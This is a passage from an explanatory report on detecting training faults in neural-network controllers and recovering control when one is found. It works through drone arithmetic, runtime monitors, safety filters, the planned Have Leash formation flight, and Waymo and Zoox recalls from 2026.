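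Experience in service is also of limited help. According to Kaindl and Kramer, IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronics, includes a way to estimate failure probabilities from a program's operating history, but it applies only to exactly the same software. A retrained network is different software, so a team that retrains every month would have to start a new operating history each time. With a high learning rate, even a neighbouring checkpoint may behave differently.

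### Waymo's construction-zone recall

In June 2026 Waymo recalled the driving software in its robotaxis because the vehicles could enter closed construction zones on freeways and keep driving at speed. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, covers 3,871 vehicles. These are all the vehicles running Waymo's fifth-generation system that could drive on freeways without a driver, and the report puts the share with the defect at 100 per cent.

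The filing lists 13 events. One car on April 11 and five on April 19 drove past signs for closed ramps into planned construction zones in Phoenix. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones that closed off the adjacent lane and entered lanes with active construction. Twelve of the 13 events fell on two days, and such clustering is to be expected when cars with the same software meet the same conditions. The chronology lists no collisions, so these events were hazards but not accidents.

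The description of the defect gives two explanations, joined by "and/or". The cars may have failed to recognise the construction zone, or they may have entered it by "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards". The filing does not name those hazards. The second explanation concerns how the system ranks competing dangers. For example, moving away from a fast vehicle in the next lane is sensible, but not if it puts the car among road workers. In Smith and colleagues' terms, failing to recognise the zone would be an output in error, while the wrong ranking could produce a hazard even if every detection were accurate. Another Waymo recall in 2026 suggests a similar gap between detection and response. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), cars on faster roads might slow but not stop after detecting a flooded lane.

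The remedy addressed both explanations. By June 29 Waymo had updated every vehicle that can drive without a human driver with software that recognises construction zones better, gives them more weight relative to other dangers and slows the car when it may be in one. Waymo also changed its operations to help keep cars out of planned construction zones and give them more remote assistance if they entered one.

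Similar incidents continued afterward. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports at least eight between October 1 and November 6, and three more cars in coned-off lanes a few days after a further software update. On November 11, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Waymo then stopped freeway operations across the country and filed a second recall over closed lanes on November 19. The second recall covers all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). On November 20, Waymo was still working on the remedy and reported no collisions or injuries from these events, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving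 cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

These counts are not enough to calculate a hazard rate because the June filing does not give the total number of closures the cars encountered.

The public record does not attribute the hazard to a training fault. The cause field is blank in both the version of the June filing that NHTSA dates June 17 and the amended version of July 2. NHTSA's letter acknowledging the recall, *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026), classifies the component only as self-driving software. The wrong ranking could have come from a network trained with an unsuitable reward or from priorities an engineer wrote by hand. The 100 per cent figure does not show which, because every car would share either mistake.

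## Detecting a training fault before and during operation

A team can catch a training fault while the network trains, in tests before release, or once the machine is in service. Catching it early takes fewer resources, because restarting a training run uses only computing time. But faults that show the fewest signs during training are the most likely to reach service.

### Signals during training

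Training programs normally log the loss, and engineers can add other signals at little cost.

| Signal | What raises the alarm | What slips through |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | It shoots up, oscillates or stops falling early | A steady loss that is higher than it need be |
| Gradient size | It explodes or shrinks to almost nothing | Gradients of normal size calculated from wrong labels |
| Share of inactive units | Many units output zero for every example | Units that are active on only a few examples |
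| Weight change per step | The weights barely move, or move by a large fraction of their own size | Ordinary steps that keep circling the optimum |

It is easy to detect a weight that diverges but hard to detect one that only fluctuates around its optimum. For the single weight with λ = 10 and label noise of variance 1, the average loss is 0.5 even at the optimal value. In training, the average settles at about 0.53 with a learning rate of 0.01 and at 1.0 with a rate of 0.05. Because the loss levels off in both runs, an alarm triggered by rising loss would miss the fault. Only comparing the two runs shows that about half the loss at the higher rate was avoidable.

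Monitors can also raise false alarms. Norton's agents reached expert level at Pong with only a few active units in a layer of 64, so a monitor for inactive units would have flagged a network that played well.

### Tools that look for the cause

An engineer who receives an alarm still has to work out what to change. AutoTrainer, an early diagnostic tool, trains a saved network with its given settings, including the learning rate, and records the accuracy, loss and gradients. It checks these against fixed rules for five symptoms: vanishing gradients, exploding gradients, dying ReLUs, oscillating loss and slow convergence. If it finds a symptom, it tries built-in remedies, such as changing the learning rate or capping the gradients, in a set order until the symptom disappears or no remedies are left.

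DeepLocalize looks for numerical errors during training and reports the layer and the step where they occur. One of its diagnoses, "Model Does Not Learn", points to a wrong learning rate. *DeepDiagnosis* (2021) extends this approach to eight symptoms and suggests a fix, but leaves the repair to the engineer.

*Fault Localisation and Repair for DL Systems* compares four such tools with GPT-4, a general-purpose language model from 2023. DeepDiagnosis and UMLAUT monitor training, and UMLAUT also checks the program's structure. Neuralint applies 23 rules to the program without running it. DeepFD retrains the network 20 times and passes the results to classifiers trained on faulty programs. GPT-4 received only the code and a short description of the task. The table gives recall, the share of the known fault types that each tool identified, averaged over 13 inserted and 9 real faults.

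| Tool | Recall, inserted faults | Recall, real faults | Recall, all faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFD | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| Neuralint | 0.31 | 0.08 | 0.22 |
| UMLAUT | 0.31 | 0.07 | 0.21 |
| DeepDiagnosis | 0.23 | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| GPT-4 | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.84 |

GPT-4 achieved this partly by making many suggestions, an average of 6.5 per program, and only 39 per cent of the fault types it named were among the known ones. Some of the others may have been valid, because a faulty program can often be repaired in several ways. Counting alternative repairs as correct raised DeepFD's recall to 0.61 and GPT-4's to 0.91. Current language models are much better at programming than GPT-4, so a team using one now could probably do better than these figures.

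The results for the learning rate are less encouraging. It was the only fault in three of the 22 programs. Two of these faults were inserted using DeepCrime, and the third was a real fault that had raised the network's loss from 0.13 to 7.20. Neuralint identified one of the inserted faults and UMLAUT the other, while DeepFD and DeepDiagnosis identified neither. GPT-4 found both every time. All four conventional tools missed the real fault, and GPT-4's average recall on it was only 0.10. DeepCrime can only lower the learning rate, so detecting the inserted faults does not show that a tool would recognise an excessive one.

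AutoTrainer apparently detected no symptom in one of these networks, a digit classifier whose accuracy had dropped from 99 to 85 per cent. The wrong learning rate had cut the accuracy of the other, a news classifier, from 82 to 37 per cent, and after AutoTrainer's repair it was 34 per cent. The repair may have failed because AutoTrainer continues training from the flawed weights instead of starting again. Across the whole benchmark, its median repair recovered 18 per cent of the improvement that the known fix gives, compared with 55 per cent for a random search through the settings.

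Nikanjam and colleagues built DRLinter, a fault checker for reinforcement learning programs, alongside their taxonomy of faults. It converts a program into a graph of its parts and the links between them, then applies a rule for each type of fault, such as a missing exploration step. On 15 synthetic and six real faulty programs, it found 75 per cent of the faults and reported no false positives. It covers only one training method, deep Q-learning, and examines only the code. It is therefore better suited to detecting a missing step than a bad learning rate, because whether 0.001 is too high depends on the data and the network.

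Every program in both evaluations had a fault, so neither evaluation measured how often such a tool raises an alarm about a sound program.

### Programs the tool has not met

Tools that learn from past training runs can also perform poorly on programs absent from their training data. *Evaluation-Strategy Gap in Fault Diagnosis of Deep Learning Programs* (Jahan, 2026) tested a simple classifier that sorted faults into four types, using records of 5,542 training runs with inserted faults, made from 38 real programs. When runs of the same program appeared in both the training data and the test data, the classifier's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracies on the four types) was 0.469. On new programs, it fell to 0.279, barely above the 0.25 expected from guessing.

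The classifier had partly learned to recognise programs rather than faults. Each program's loss and gradients follow a characteristic pattern, so if a program often appears with one type of fault, the classifier can predict the fault by recognising the program. Detection rates on a new controller may therefore be far lower than the published ones.

Measurements of curvature transferred better to unfamiliar programs, where they helped to detect catastrophic instability, which Jahan defined as a loss above one million. This fits the theory, since the stability limit depends on curvature. But the instability usually appeared at the start of training, so the alarm is more useful for saving computing time than for protecting the public.

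### When the loss curve looks normal

Training can be faulty even while the loss falls, and the best recent figures on this come from language models. *Plumbline* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Amazon uses to check training before a long run. The system found 61 problems across five language models and three training frameworks. Of these, 32 were silent, meaning that training continued with no error message and a falling loss. At least 16 of the silent problems occurred in runs that had passed a check for stable training.

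In one run, the software had loaded some of the weights with rows and columns swapped. The loss started at 17.08 instead of 1.48, but then fell, and the run passed. In another, 92 per cent of a sample of weights that should have changed in a step kept their old values, although the loss looked normal. The learning rate was 0.000005, and the program stored its weights in a coarse number format. Near 0.02, neighbouring values in that format are about 0.00012 apart, so a change of 0.000005 is lost to rounding. Measuring how much the weights change in each step would expose this fault.

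Some silent problems affected the learning rate. Training runs save their state so that they can resume after an interruption, and some resumed with the wrong position in the learning-rate schedule or the wrong step count. A run that restarts its schedule near the end of training could finish at far too high a rate. In one case where the step count was wrong, the loss differed from that of an uninterrupted run by up to 3.7 per cent, while repeated uninterrupted runs differed from each other by at most 0.02 per cent. Without an uninterrupted run for comparison, an engineer would be unlikely to notice the error.

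Wen and colleagues found most silent problems by comparing each part of training with a reference that the code under test had not produced. For example, they recalculated the gradients of one step independently and raised an alarm if the two results differed by more than four times the normal numerical noise. The difference reached 3.44 times the noise in steps with no known defect and was at least 4.35 times the noise in defective steps that failed the check. A limit of 3 would therefore have caused false alarms, and a limit of 5 would have missed at least one defect.

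These checks show whether a run follows its training recipe. If an engineer writes an excessive learning rate into the recipe, the software will apply it correctly and the checks will pass. Engineers have to detect that fault from the behaviour of the finished network.

### Several seeds, several checkpoints

Engineers can look for a training fault by retraining the network with several random seeds, which set its starting weights and the order of its training examples. Large differences in behaviour between the resulting networks suggest that the outcome of training depends too much on chance.

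If 9 per cent of the possible checkpoints for the one-weight drone trained at the high learning rate are unstable, five retrained networks will all be stable 62 per cent of the time. The team would have to train 32 to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing an unstable one. But it can detect the fault without waiting for a crash, because five networks are enough to show that the weight k varies more at the high rate, where its standard deviation is 0.30, than at the low one, where it is 0.02. In a large network, individual weights are not comparable between seeds, so engineers have to compare commands or completed flights instead.

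Some variation in accuracy between identical training runs is normal. Wen and colleagues cite earlier research in which it reached 2.9 percentage points, even with fixed seeds. If a controller scores two points higher when trained at half the learning rate, with only one run at each rate, the difference may be due to chance.

A team can compare neighbouring checkpoints from a single run without retraining. It has to test them in closed loop, because the two-legged walker's reward could collapse between checkpoints while its loss barely changed. If three of the last ten checkpoints crash in simulated flight, the team has good reason to distrust the other seven. The checkpoint with the best score needs a new test on different flights before release, because picking the best of ten selects partly for luck.

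Comparing networks across seeds or checkpoints does not reveal a fault that they all share. For example, if the recorded steering angles lag behind the images in the training data, every network will turn late.

### Simulation and stress tests

Closed-loop simulation can expose that delay, because the car will run wide in bends. It is less reliable at finding faults that appear only in rare conditions. Suppose a car drives into low sun on 1 per cent of its trips and leaves its lane on one in 40 of those. A thousand simulated trips chosen at random would have only a 22 per cent chance of revealing the defect.

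A stress test concentrates on the difficult condition. With 100 trips, all in low sun, the chance of seeing the defect is 92 per cent. The tester can also use a program to vary the height of the sun, the speed and the sharpness of the bend, and search for the worst combination.

But a stress test can reveal failures in low sun only if somebody thinks to include low sun and the simulator reproduces it well. A network may cope with simulated glare and fail in real glare, or the reverse. The failure rate in the test also differs from the rate on the road, and converting one to the other requires knowing how often the car meets low sun. In this example, one failure in 40 stressful trips corresponds to one in 4,000 ordinary trips.

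### Proofs for small controllers

Simulation tests one flight at a time, while formal verification uses mathematics to cover every flight that starts within a given range of conditions. In reachability analysis, one such method, engineers calculate a set containing every state the machine could reach, then check whether the whole set is safe.

The drone with one weight shows how this works. Suppose it starts within 1 m of its line and a gust can push it by up to 0.3 m per step. If it is within r metres of the line now, then at the next step it will be within

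|1.1 − k| × r + 0.3

With k = 0.5, the limit shrinks from 1 m to 0.9 m and then towards 0.75 m, so the drone can never reach the boundary 10 m away. With k = 0.05, the limit grows at every step and passes 10 m after 1.7 seconds. With k = 0.95, it shrinks towards about 0.35 m. The checkpoints with k = 0.05 and k = 0.95 have the same loss, but verification shows that the first is dangerous and the second is safe.

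The proof holds only if its assumptions are true. A drone with k = 0.15 stays within 6 m of the line if no gust exceeds 0.3 m per step. If gusts can reach 0.6 m per step, the limit rises to 12 m and the guarantee no longer holds.

Careless calculation can also make a safe controller look dangerous. Within 1 m of the line, the drone with k = 0.5 has a command between −0.5 and 0.5, while the uncorrected motion would take it to between −1.1 and 1.1. Adding the two ranges gives a deviation of up to 1.6 m, even without gusts. This is far too pessimistic, because the command always opposes the deviation. An analysis of a network produces similarly loose ranges when it ignores how the units' values depend on one another.

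Lan, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Runtime Monitoring and Fault Detection for Neural Network-Controlled Systems*, keep those links by giving each ReLU a variable that is either on or off. Their cruise-control network has five inputs and 30 ReLUs, which allows about a billion combinations. An optimisation program rules out most without trying each one, and finds the exact limits of the network's output in an average of 0.006 seconds per time step. However, each extra ReLU can double the work in the worst case, and a camera network may have many thousands. Verifying that a car brakes for every pedestrian would also require someone to define mathematically which images show a pedestrian, a problem that faster computers will not solve.

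### Unfamiliar inputs and disagreeing networks

Once the machine is in service, a monitor has to judge each input or command as it arrives. A novelty detector measures how far an input lies from the training data and raises an alarm when that distance exceeds a set limit. Lan and colleagues cite a system for taxiing aircraft that combines such a check with measurements of the aircraft's position relative to the runway.

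Novelty detectors are better suited to faults in the dataset than to an excessive learning rate. If a car trained only by day drives at night, nearly every image will differ from its training data, and the detector can flag the difference. An excessive learning rate can leave a network behaving badly even on inputs that closely resemble its training data, which a novelty detector would not flag.

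Uncertainty estimates work better for that fault. A common method is to train several networks from different seeds, run them side by side and raise an alarm when their commands disagree. When the one-weight drone is 1 m off its line, commands from networks trained at the low learning rate differ by about 0.02 m, while those from networks trained at the high rate typically differ by 0.30 m. The onboard computer must be able to run all the networks at once. The method also fails when the networks share a mistake, such as the delayed steering angles.

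### Comparing the motion with a model

Another kind of monitor uses the equations of motion. At each step, Lan and colleagues' monitor calculates the highest and lowest values that the machine's position, speed and acceleration could have, given stated limits on disturbances and sensor noise. It raises a fault alarm if the command or a measurement falls outside its predicted range. A separate check tests whether the whole predicted range lies within safe limits. If this check fails, the machine may be in danger, or the range may just be too wide.

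Lan and colleagues tested the monitor on a simulated car following another, with ten decisions a second. The monitor detected an oscillating error of up to 0.3 m/s² added to the acceleration command. It missed the same error when it used wider bounds from a faster method. *Run-Time Safety Monitoring of Neural-Network-Enabled Dynamical Systems* (2021) introduced that method to avoid trouble with large networks. In two further tests, Lan and colleagues corrupted the reported position of the car ahead by up to 5 m and its reported speed by up to 1 m/s. The command stayed within its range both times, but the measured distance between the cars did not, so the second check caught both faults. These are single demonstrations with faults in the actuator and the data, so they give no detection rate or false-alarm rate.

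A weight defect would probably not set off the fault alarm. The monitor calculates the expected commands from the deployed weights, so a badly trained network behaves as predicted. For the drone with k = 0.05, the deviation grows by 5 per cent per step, as the monitor predicts.

If the boundary is 10 m from the line and the safety check predicts one step ahead, its alarm comes only 0.1 seconds before the drone crosses the boundary. Setting the alarm at 5 m gives 1.6 seconds of warning, but a healthy drone pushed 5 m off course by a strong gust will also trigger it.

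Comparing the drone's motion with that of a good controller would give an earlier warning. The expert's command brings a drone from 1 m to 0.6 m in one step, while the network with k = 0.05 takes it to 1.05 m. A gust of at most 0.3 m cannot explain the 0.45 m difference, so the alarm can sound after 0.1 seconds, 4.7 seconds before the crossing. The alarm would also sound for k = 0.15, which takes the drone to 0.95 m, although that drone returns to its line in calm air. This monitor needs a trustworthy expert on board, or at least a model of one. If the expert is fast enough to run in flight, the team may not need the network.

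### The arithmetic of false alarms

A monitor that judges every command gets many chances to be wrong. At ten decisions a second and a false-alarm rate of 0.0001 per decision, the number of false alarms per hour is

10 × 3,600 × 0.0001 = 3.6

Genuine alarms are much rarer. In the earlier estimate for a car, the network responded wrongly about once in 100 hours, and the monitor and backup together handled nine in ten of those responses. That makes 0.009 useful alarms an hour, or about 400 false alarms for each useful one. If every alarm makes the car brake, the unnecessary braking becomes a danger on a busy road. If a human operator handles the alarms, a fleet of 1,000 cars driving ten hours a day will produce 36,000 false alarms daily, and the operator will soon stop taking any alarm seriously.

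Raising the monitor's threshold reduces false alarms but makes it miss more dangerous inputs. Suppose a novelty score follows a normal distribution on harmless inputs, and dangerous inputs raise it by four standard deviations on average. A threshold that gives 3.6 false alarms an hour catches 61 per cent of the dangerous inputs. A threshold that gives one false alarm every ten hours, or about 0.000003 per decision, catches 29 per cent.

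Responding only after several alarms in a row is often a better remedy. If false alarms were independent, three in a row would occur about once in 28 million hours. Waiting for the third alarm delays the response by 0.2 seconds, during which a car at 20 m/s travels 4 m. But false alarms are seldom independent. An odd but harmless reflection may stay in view for several seconds and trigger several in a row, so the real improvement will be smaller. A detection rate therefore means little without the false-alarm rate and warning time.

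### Smoke at a fire scene

A missed detection led Zoox, Amazon's self-driving car company, to recall its whole fleet of 105 robotaxis in July 2026. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), an empty Zoox car met heavy smoke on June 20 that hid an active fire scene with no cones around it yet. The car drove in, then braked hard while trying to steer away, and stopped. A remote operator guided it as it reversed out, and firefighters then closed two of the three lanes with cones. Zoox found no injuries and no other events of this kind.

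The defect was that the software might not detect and respond to heavy smoke. NHTSA warned in its recall acknowledgment letter, *ADS Software May Fail to Detect and Respond to Heavy Smoke* (2026), that this could increase the risk of a crash or impede first responders. The hard braking suggests that the car eventually detected something, but only after it had entered the scene. An alarm would have counted as a detection here only if it had come early enough for the car to stop outside the scene.

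A stress test can cover a condition like smoke once somebody has thought of it, and regulators had seen related failures. CNA's *Zoox recalls self-driving cars because they may not detect smoke* reports that a week before the recall, the head of NHTSA wrote to self-driving car companies about vehicles that failed to recognise flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones.

Zoox released updated software to the fleet on July 15, 25 days after the event. The filing describes the update as enhancing an "existing capability" to detect heavy smoke, so the developers had not overlooked smoke altogether. Zoox investigated the root cause but has not said publicly whether it lay in training, and the filing's field for the cause is blank. The training data may have contained too little smoke, a training setting may have made the network poor at recognising it, or an engineer may have set a detection threshold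 too high by hand.

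## Recovering control after a fault is detected

As the Zoox case showed, an alarm can come too late to be useful.

### The deadline for recovery

The recoverable set contains the states from which a backup controller can still keep the system safe. Before the machine leaves this set, a monitor has to detect the problem, control has to pass to the backup, and the backup's manoeuvre has to start taking effect:

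detection time + switching time + response time ≤ time until the machine leaves the recoverable set

In the drone example, the deviation follows next x = 1.1x + u, and the badly trained network with k = 0.05 lets it grow by 5 per cent per step. Motors can only do so much, so suppose that no command can exceed 0.5 in either direction. At a deviation of x metres, the strongest possible correction gives

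next x = 1.1x − 0.5

which is smaller than x only if x is below 5. The recoverable set is therefore everything within 5 m of the line, although the safety boundary is 10 m away. Starting from 1 m, the drone is at 4.76 m at step 32 and just over 5 m at step 33. The table shows what happens if a backup takes over at different times and corrects as strongly as it can.

| Backup takes over | Deviation at that moment | What follows |
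|---|---|---|
| Step 20 (2.0 s) | 2.65 m | Within 1 m of the line after 0.6 s |
| Step 32 (3.2 s) | 4.76 m | Within 1 m of the line after 3.0 s |
| Step 33 (3.3 s) | 5.003 m | Crosses the boundary 7.8 s later |
| Step 48 (4.8 s) | 10.4 m | Already outside and moving away |

Full correction at step 33 is too late to prevent the drone from crossing the boundary, even though it still seems to have plenty of room. The correction only delays the crossing from 4.8 to 11.1 seconds. An alarm at the boundary therefore sounds 1.6 seconds too late. Even the alarm set at 5 m, which predicts one step ahead, sounds at step 32 and works only if the backup takes over within that step. The monitor that compares the drone with an expert's model sounds after 0.1 seconds, which leaves 3.1 seconds for the rest of the recovery.

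Gusts leave the backup less time to act. If a gust can push the drone outward by 0.3 m per step, the strongest correction moves it back inward only when 1.1x − 0.5 + 0.3 is less than x, so the recoverable set shrinks to 2 m. With the worst gust at every step, the drone is at 1.72 m after two steps and 2.10 m after three, so the backup has to act within 0.2 seconds.

### Switching, latching and filtering

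Run-time assurance is a separate mechanism that monitors the system and changes or replaces unsafe commands. At every step, it receives the machine's state and the network's proposed command, and calculates the state that command would lead to. It passes safe commands through unchanged. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) describes several ways to handle unsafe ones.

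A switching design carries out a planned safety manoeuvre and then returns control to the network. Suppose the drone's backup takes over at the first step beyond 4 m, brings the drone back to within 1 m of the line and returns control to the network. Because the network's weights have not changed, the drone drifts out again, and the backup has to take over about every 4.5 seconds.

A latched design keeps the backup in control until the machine meets stated criteria, such as having landed. This suits a defect in the network's weights, since the input that triggered it may still be present when the network regains control. Ending the flight is excessive, though, for a sensor glitch that lasts one reading.

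A filtering design makes the smallest change to the network's command that keeps the machine safe. Hobbs and colleagues chose it for their aircraft because it interferes least with the mission and intervenes more smoothly than a switch.

### How a filter chooses the command

The filter needs a function h(x) that measures how far inside the recoverable set the machine is. It is positive inside the set and zero at the edge. Suppose the machine's state changes at the rate f(x) + g(x)u, where f(x) is its motion without any command and g(x)u is the effect of the command u. At each step the filter then solves this problem:

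find the u that minimises ‖u_network − u‖²

subject to ∇h·f(x) + ∇h·g(x)u + α(h) ≥ 0

The second line is the barrier condition. Its first two terms give the rate of change of h. The function α increases with h and is zero at the edge. Far inside the set, α(h) is large, so the machine may approach the edge quickly. As it gets closer it has to slow down, and at the edge it may not move outward at all. A machine with several dangers to avoid has a barrier condition for each, and the filter has to satisfy them all at once.

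The drone moves in steps, so its version of the condition lets the margin shrink by at most 20 per cent per step. The margin is h = 4 − |x|, the distance in metres to a limit set 1 m inside the edge of the recoverable set. At a deviation of 2 m the margin is 2 m, so the next deviation may be up to 2.4 m. The network's command of −0.1 would lead to 2.1 m, and the filter passes it on. At 3.5 m the next deviation may be at most 3.6 m. The network outputs −0.175, which would lead to 3.675 m, so the filter sends −0.25 instead. At 4 m the filter replaces the network's −0.2 with −0.4, which holds the drone at 4 m.

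The filter first intervenes just beyond 3.2 m, and the drone then drifts slowly towards 4 m and stays there. Because the filter corrects only as much as safety requires, the drone never gets near the boundary but doesn't return to its line. A delivery drone in this condition would be safe only until its battery ran low.

Finding h is the hard part. Designers usually start from an obvious constraint, such as a minimum distance between two aircraft, but a state can satisfy the constraint and still lead to an unavoidable violation. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of an aircraft that is at the minimum distance from another but closing too fast to avoid a collision. Suppose an aircraft is 100 m outside the minimum distance, is closing at 30 m/s and can reduce that speed by 3 m/s every second. It needs 30²/(2 × 3) = 150 m to stop closing, so it has already left the recoverable set. Here h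 would be the remaining distance minus v²/(2a), where v is the closing speed and a is the available deceleration.

The guarantee also depends on an accurate equation of motion. If a heavy parcel makes the drone's deviation grow by 15 per cent per step instead of 10, the strongest correction works only within 3.3 m of the line. A filter designed to hold the drone at 4 m would then fail, because the deviation there would keep growing even under the strongest correction.

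### A planned formation flight

Hobbs and colleagues analysed a proposed flight test named Have Leash, in which a neural network would fly a wingman aircraft into formation behind one flown by a human pilot. The wingman would be either the X-62 VISTA (a modified F-16) or a Learjet with similar equipment. The network would be trained by reinforcement learning, using proximal policy optimisation (PPO).

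The network outputs pitch, roll, speed and yaw commands. A filter changes any command that would bring the aircraft too close together or take the wingman across a geofence, the edge of the permitted airspace. An envelope monitor then checks quantities such as airspeed, roll and the angle at which the wings meet the air. If any of these exceeds its limit, the monitor switches control to a safety pilot on board. The pilot can also take over at any time, and watches for problems the computers don't monitor, such as turbulence behind the lead aircraft.

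The monitor's limits are narrower than what the aircraft can physically do, which gives the pilot room to recover. The filter has to keep its manoeuvres within the monitor's limits, because otherwise a sharp turn to avoid a collision could trip the monitor and force the pilot to take over mid-manoeuvre. How much buffer to leave between the filter and the monitor was still an open design question.

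The team used the hazard analysis method STPA to work through how each signal between these parts could be wrong, missing, early or late, and wrote requirements to match. Some of them concern the recovery mechanism itself:

| What could go wrong | What the requirements call for |
|---|---|
| The filter receives an implausible position | It checks inputs against their history and the aircraft's limits, and alerts the pilot |
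| The network sends nothing | The filter uses the last command, or continues the present manoeuvre if there was none |
| The filter calculates too slowly | It must finish within part of each control cycle |
| No safe command exists | The filter alerts the pilot |
| Someone turns the filter back on when the aircraft is already too close | The interface checks for this and warns first |
| The filter sends nothing | Control passes to the safety pilot |

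The filter's recovery manoeuvres must also stay within the structural limits of the aircraft and the physical limits of the pilot, so the backup cannot always use the strongest correction available. The recoverable set, meaning the states from which the aircraft can still be saved, is therefore smaller than a calculation from engine power and wing area would suggest.

The only cause listed in the analysis for unsafe network commands is training that did not take the safety constraints into account. The requirement is to penalise violations during training, run the filter during training, or both. The test plan includes networks trained with and without the filter, which matters because a network trained with a filter might learn to rely on it. An excessive learning rate is not listed as a cause, but the filter would handle its effects in the same way because it evaluates a command by what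 it would lead to, regardless of why the network issued it.

This analysis was done before the test, so it has no figures for how often the filter would succeed. Hobbs and colleagues describe their requirements as early work and leave the designers to set acceptable rates of missed and needless interventions. In an earlier test, Have Raider, the aircraft carried an automatic collision avoidance system that only recorded when it would have intervened, while the safety pilot made any actual interventions. Such a trial can measure needless interventions and reveal at least some missed ones before the system is given control.

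### Wrong data and shared defects

A backup cannot correct an error that it shares with the network. If the drone's position sensor reports half the true deviation, a backup set to take over at 4 m does so at 8 m, far outside the recoverable set. In Have Leash, the network, the filter and the envelope monitor all receive the same position reports, so a plausible but wrong report could affect all three at once. The pilots see these reports too but can also look out of the window, and the analysis relies on that as the independent check. An unmanned aircraft would need a different independent check, such as a second kind of sensor.

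Hobbs and colleagues suggest running the filter's calculation twice, which would detect a computer failure in flight but not a mistake in the formula. Similarly, extra copies of a network do not protect against a weight defect.

A backup controller is weaker if it shares a camera with the network, as the monitor was in the low-sun example. A controller that uses radar and equations of motion is therefore a better backup for a camera network than a second network, even if it drives worse on average.

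A defect in weights shared across a fleet can also overwhelm the remote operators. If 40 cars get stuck in the same storm and ten operators need five minutes for each car, the last cars wait 15 minutes for help. Operators who cope easily with one breakdown a day may be unable to respond in time when the defect affects many cars at once.

### Needless interventions

A safety mechanism can cause harm by acting when it should not. In Have Leash, sensor noise near a limit could trip the envelope monitor and end a test unnecessarily. Hobbs and colleagues count this as a hazard because a failed test is itself a loss and repeating the flight exposes the pilots to more risk. To address the noise problem, they require that the network be trained to stay within the limits even when its inputs are noisy.

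The usual way to recover control of a self-driving car is to stop it. A stopped car is unlikely to hit anyone, but stopping is not always safe, because a row of stopped cars can delay an ambulance. In early May 2026, a Waymo robotaxi in Austin blocked traffic, apparently because of water on the road. Witnesses said that human drivers in the next lane got through easily, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo software recall issued after vehicle swept away by Texas floodwaters*. In December 2025, robotaxis stopped in traffic during power outages in San Francisco and caused gridlock, according to IBTimes UK's *Why Did Waymo Recall 3,800 Robotaxis?* (2026).

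### Waiting for a human

If the drone's backup is a human operator who needs two seconds to understand the alarm and take the controls, the alarm has to sound by step 12, when the drone is only 1.8 m off its path. Ordinary gusts may push a drone with no fault that far, so relying on a slow backup means accepting more false alarms.

The safety pilot in Have Leash has advantages that most operators lack. The flights take place by day in good visibility, every manoeuvre is planned in advance, and the pilot has no other tasks. Even so, the analysis covers cases where the pilot loses sight of the lead aircraft, is distracted or blacks out under high acceleration. A faulty status display could also leave the pilot unaware that the computer has given up control. A pilot who does not know the filter's limits may take over too early, so the requirements include briefing the pilot on those limits before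 each test.

A pilot and an adaptive controller can also work against each other. *Neural Network-based Control Systems with Application to Flight Control* (2026) describes flight tests of a control system meant to adapt to faults, conducted between 2006 and 2008. With simulated or real faults in the control surfaces, the results ranged from a slight improvement in pitch to occasional rolling oscillations of the kind that a pilot's own corrections sustain. NASA's next project, which began in 2009, aimed for adaptive controllers that were easier to understand and verify.

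### Waymo's flooded-road recall

On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo robotaxi in San Antonio reached a flooded road with a 40 mph speed limit. Waymo's recall report to NHTSA states that the car detected water it might not be able to cross and continued at reduced speed. The flood washed it into a creek. Another empty Waymo car had been stranded in floodwater in the city about two weeks earlier, according to Texas Public Radio's *Waymo set to return to San Antonio after flood incidents paused service* (2026).

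In this case, detection worked but recovery failed. A car at 40 mph that brakes at 5 m/s² needs about 32 m to stop, or 64 m if the wet road halves its grip. The car is in the recoverable set as long as the water is farther away than its stopping distance. Slowing to 20 mph cuts that distance to a quarter and gives the car more time, but it must still stop before it reaches the water. Once deep water lifts the wheels off the road, neither brakes nor steering can help.

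The recall covered 3,791 vehicles, all of which had the defect. The field for the cause of the defect is blank, as in the construction-zone filing, so the case is not evidence of a training fault. The software may have misjudged the depth of the water, or an engineer may have written a rule that allowed cars to proceed slowly through it.

Waymo's first response, begun on the day of the accident, was to use weather controls and map changes to keep its cars away from faster roads when and where flooding was likely. This makes the cars less likely to encounter floodwater but doesn't improve how they respond to it, and it depends on knowing where flooding will occur.

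A month later, a storm in Atlanta flooded streets before the National Weather Service had sent a flash flood advisory. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods* (2026) describes how a car carrying one of the paper's journalists got stuck in water three times. It drove into one flooded road at normal speed, and a remote agent had to reverse it out of water twice. The journalist received a notification with an estimated wait of 54 minutes for roadside help, but a car with a human driver arrived in about 20. Waymo told the paper that weather service alerts were only one of its inputs. Transport Topics' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk* reports that the company halted service in five cities because of the risk of flooding.

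Waymo resumed public rides in San Antonio in September, after software updates improved how its cars detect and respond to floodwater, according to CultureMap San Antonio's *Waymo reboots San Antonio robotaxis after April flooding incident* (2026). On November 18 it paused service in San Francisco because several cars had got stuck on flooded streets and caused traffic jams, according to Campbell's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026). A traffic jam is a much better outcome than a car in a creek, but the cars still needed someone to get them out.

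### Repairing the network

Recovering control during operation saves the machine but doesn't change the network's weights. On the drone's next flight, the same input will expose the same defect. Repairing the defect requires changing the network, which is done on the ground and takes days or months.

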